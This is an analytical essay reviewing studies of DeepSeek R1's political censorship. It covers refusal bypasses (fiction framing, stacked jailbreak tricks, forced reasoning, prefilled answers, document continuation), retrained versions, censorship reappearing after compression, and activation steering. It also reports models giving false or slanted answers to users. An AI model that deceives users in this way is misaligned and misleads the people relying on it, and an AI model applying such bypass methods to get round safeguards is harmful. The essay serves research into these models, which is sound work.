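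Refusal rates for the newer models still need a comparison, just as Webster's 85% did. *Model Audit* tested models in Chinese and English, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so DeepSeek's rate alone doesn't show Chinese censorship.

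## What the bypasses show about how deep the censorship goes

Webster took the ease of getting past R1's refusals as a sign that DeepSeek had made no substantial effort to align the model "below the surface". That conclusion combines three claims that need separate evidence: that R1's refusals are easy to avoid, that R1 still knows the facts it withholds, and that its answers are free of political slant once the refusals are bypassed. The evidence for the first two is strong, but the evidence on slant is thinner and more mixed.

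### How Promptfoo got past the refusals

Webster describes four kinds of bypass. Some prompts dropped the Chinese context, for example by moving a question to the United States, North Korea or an invented regime. Others asked for general historical background, or presented the request as part of a novel. The most elaborate prompts combined several known tricks for confusing a model. His post gives no success rates.

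Some of these bypasses don't elicit the censored information. An answer about repression in North Korea contains nothing about Xinjiang. A novel might include accurate facts about Tiananmen, but a reader who didn't already know them couldn't distinguish them from invented details. Only the stacked tricks are clearly aimed at getting an answer to the original request.

Many of Promptfoo's prompts also asked for harmful content, so a bypass that gets R1 to explain hacking methods to a fictional dissident may have gotten past ordinary safety training rather than political censorship.

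### Getting R1 to reason first

Naseh and colleagues ran a much better test of whether the refusals are easy to avoid, because they had already removed the harmful requests and they counted the results. R1's censored replies normally came without a reasoning trace, so they tried to get the model to start reasoning before it answered. If the first attempt failed, they made a stronger one. This produced a trace and an answer for 9,815 of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored (97.86%). Two attempts were enough for most prompts.

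Of the other 215 replies, 13 were plain refusals. In the remaining 202, R1 reasoned at length and then declined anyway.

In a test reported in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, researchers forced the 70-billion-parameter distilled model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three. This suggests that skipping the reasoning does not by itself make R1 refuse. It seems more likely that R1 learned to produce the empty trace and the canned reply together in response to certain subjects, and that interrupting the start of this response usually stops the rest.

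The form of the request also affects whether R1 censors its answer. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise and translate the 1,965 articles from the China Digital Times archive, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship in either task. This shows that sensitive content alone doesn't trigger a refusal, though it doesn't test R1's knowledge, since the texts supplied the facts. The researchers suggest that direct questions are the more likely trigger.

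### Retrained versions of R1

The 97.86% figure counts every answer, accurate or not. The best check on their accuracy is a comparison with a version of R1 that another company had retrained to answer.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, retrained R1 to remove the censorship and called the result R1-1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to detect questions about them, which it used to collect 40,000 user prompts in several languages. It also gathered factual answers for the retraining, but has not disclosed exactly where they came from.

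Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 prompts to R1-1776, and it censored none. For 600 of the prompts, they had two OpenAI models judge whether R1-1776's answer was more accurate than the one the original R1 gave when made to reason. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

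With 600 prompts, both margins are unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges chose the better of two answers, so a winning answer could still contain errors, and the judges could also be wrong. Even so, the original R1 would be unlikely to do this well against a model trained on factual answers if its own training had erased the facts.

In Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, the company says that the retraining had no impact on R1's core reasoning abilities. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the page for a second retrained version, reports a significant drop for R1-1776 on a test of mathematics in Chinese. Microsoft used about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases, plus 110,000 on safety and on declining requests. On 3,300 prompts in 11 languages that covered subjects R1 had blocked, its model and R1-1776 both answered 99.3%. (Microsoft's summary says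 "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked".)

However, retraining may hide the censorship without fully removing it. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the weights' values. *Discovering Forbidden Topics* reports that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 refused ten groups of CCP-sensitive topics when compressed to eight bits, and none of them when uncompressed. In the printed example, the compressed model answers a question about Tiananmen with an empty trace and R1's stock refusal. Compression is unlikely to produce that exact reply unless the old behaviour was still in the model.

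Perplexity's own service had been running the compressed version, a problem the company had fixed by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues saw no refusals when they used the service, so they presumably used it after the fix.

### How little training it takes

Naseh and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching a model to censor. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples meant to teach reasoning, plus up to 30 questions about Taiwan with R1's censored replies. They then tested the model on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

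With 30 added examples, the model censored 191 of the 200, or 95.5%. Ten examples brought the rate to 82%. When the researchers replaced R1's political statements in those ten examples with the same stock refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%, perhaps because one fixed sentence is easier to learn.

The model's scores in mathematics and science changed little. On one mathematics test, it got 81.2% with the 30 censored examples in its training data and 84.6% without them, and on a set of graduate-level science questions it did slightly better with them. As a side effect of the training, the model also censored more questions on other political subjects and sometimes answered ordinary science questions without reasoning first.

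So this kind of censorship is easy to install, at least in a small model and on one subject, but that doesn't show how DeepSeek did it. DeepSeek could have used a few dozen examples per subject, many thousands, or a scoring system that rewarded the official line during later training. Any of these could produce a model that recites policy when someone asks about Taiwan. The trained Qwen model's resemblance to R1 doesn't help identify the method, because the researchers trained it on R1's own replies.

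### Whether the answers are free of slant

A model that answers every question can still give false or one-sided answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) measured false answers. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and Tibet, and selected those that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, keeping 90 for the main test. They scored a false answer below a refusal, so the selection favoured questions that produce false answers. The results therefore don't measure how often these models mislead people in general.

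The researchers asked each question ten times. An AI judge checked the replies against facts drawn from GPT-4.1 mini and scored each one out of 100 for honesty, based on its accuracy and completeness. Qwen3-32B's average score was 43, and 37% of its replies contained a false statement. When the researchers showed it its own untruthful replies as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% as deceptive, compared with 8% of its truthful ones.

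The study also covered R1-0528, a full-size update that DeepSeek released in May 2025. The researchers changed the context in two ways. They either put 16 factual questions and answers on unrelated subjects before the sensitive question, or presented the question as part of a document for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

| Model and context | Honesty score | Replies with a false statement | Refusals |
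|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, asked directly | 15 | 38% | 16% |
| R1-0528, after 16 unrelated questions | 77 | 13% | 7% |
| R1-0528, continuing a document | 83 | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked directly | 94 | 4% | 0% |

When asked directly, R1-0528 replied with false statements more than twice as often as it refused to answer. A test that counted only refusals would have missed most of the problem. The model also had reasoning switched on for these questions, so having it available is not enough to make the model truthful.

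But the changes of context that reduced refusals also reduced falsehoods. When R1-0528 continued a document, it made false statements almost as rarely as GPT-4.1 mini. If its slant went much deeper than its refusals, we would expect the falsehoods to remain after the refusals were gone, but most of them disappeared too.

Two things limit what this shows. The document contrasted a censored Chinese AI with an unbiased one and asked for the unbiased answer, so it tested what R1-0528 can produce when told to drop the official line. Someone who moves a question into a novel gives no such instruction. A reply can also get every fact right but favour Beijing in what it emphasises, and a check for false statements would not detect that.

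No technique removed all the falsehoods, and in a smaller Qwen model, one technique reduced refusals without making false statements rarer. Supplying the start of an answer cut the model's refusals from 18% to 9%, but the share of replies with false statements went from 45% to 48%, a rise within the margin of error. The replies did become more informative, including 22% of the reference facts instead of 14%, and the honesty score rose from 17 to 23.

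### Changing the model from the inside

Other researchers have looked for the censorship in a model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found a pattern in the seven-billion-parameter distilled R1 that tracked whether the model skipped its reasoning. When they shifted its internal state away from that pattern, the model reasoned again, and in one example it listed political suppression and government censorship among the reasons Tiananmen is taboo.

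Frank looked for a more general "political" direction in four small models. He compared each model's average internal state on 24 CCP-sensitive prompts with its average on 24 matched controls, and took the difference as the direction. He then subtracted it while the model was answering:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the internal state at one layer, $\hat{v}$ is the political direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula removes the direction exactly. Frank used strengths from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, which go beyond removing the direction and push the state the opposite way.

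Three of the four models then gave mostly factual answers, as he reports, but they had mostly done so before. In the pooled results, with 32 replies per condition, accurate replies rose from 15 to 17 and partly factual ones from five to seven. One of the three models was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which is not Chinese. His "DeepSeek-R1" was the seven-billion-parameter distilled model, which had refused only two of 48 prompts to begin with. There was little censorship to remove, so the experiment is weak evidence about the full R1.

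The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, did have substantial censorship, but the method failed on it. The model stopped refusing but made up answers, such as replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Only 1% of 96 replies were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's political direction also encodes factual knowledge. The strength of the push may have contributed, although an equally strong push along the safety-refusal direction never made the model name the wrong event.

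García-Ferrero and colleagues had more success with a larger Qwen model of 80 billion parameters, using small adjustments at several layers. They report removing its political refusals while keeping its refusals of harmful requests, so the censorship in this model was separable from ordinary safety training. Because their judge counted state-aligned answers as refusals, this result also covers some slant. They also found that the refusal signal was spread across many dimensions rather than confined to one.

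The strongest evidence that answers can stay slanted after refusals stop comes from Frank's comparison of Qwen generations on 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese. Qwen2.5 refused 6% of the prompts and scored 4.33 out of 5 for narrative steering. Qwen3 refused 25% and scored 4.83, while Qwen3.5 refused none and scored 5. The last increase is too small to mean much, but the score stayed high while refusals rose and fell.

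These scores come from an AI judge, which is a weak point. In a related task with eight categories, AI judges agreed with a human reviewer on only 54–57% of replies, while a second human agreed with the first on 80%. But human reviewers also classified 94% of Qwen2.5's replies to 32 sensitive prompts in Chinese as propaganda.

That last figure makes the 78% that Frank reports for the distilled R1 harder to interpret. DeepSeek built that model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so Alibaba may be the source of much of its slant.

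### Whether DeepSeek did the bare minimum

Webster's reading has much in its favour, and "crude" is a fair description of R1's censorship. It applies mainly to direct questions, often fails once the model starts to reason, and leaves the underlying facts in the model. A developer determined to keep those facts from users would at least have trained R1 to withhold them in summaries and translations too.

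It is much harder to infer how much effort DeepSeek put into the censorship. The techniques that worked on R1-0528 also worked on large models from two other Chinese companies. Continuing a document raised the honesty score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B from 27 to 76, and the unrelated questions raised that of MiniMax-M2.5 from 27 to 75. Casademunt and colleagues point out that the censorship training may have been weak, or that such methods may work even on today's best models. If the second explanation is right, a developer could work hard on censorship that people still get around easily.

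"Bare minimum" also fits poorly with DeepSeek's earlier release. DeepSeek-V3, released just a month before R1, censored only about 13% of the prompts that R1 censored. If V3 was enough to satisfy the authorities, R1 went well beyond what they required. The hosted app also had its service filter, so DeepSeek was not relying on the weights alone to satisfy the authorities.

The alternative, that refusals are shallow and slant is deeper, describes the newer Qwen models better than it describes R1, since falsehoods and refusals largely disappeared together in R1-0528. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) more plausibly describes R1's censorship as a substantial part of what the model learned, but one that developers can partly edit. It rejects the idea of a "thin detachable mask" over a neutral model, because later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge,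 and the original training text was never neutral. The refusals that came back in the compressed R1-1776 fit this account well.

None of these tests can show what DeepSeek intended. *Discovering Forbidden Topics* acknowledges that its own method can't distinguish deliberate censorship from a habit that a model picked up by accident, and that doing so would require access to the training data.
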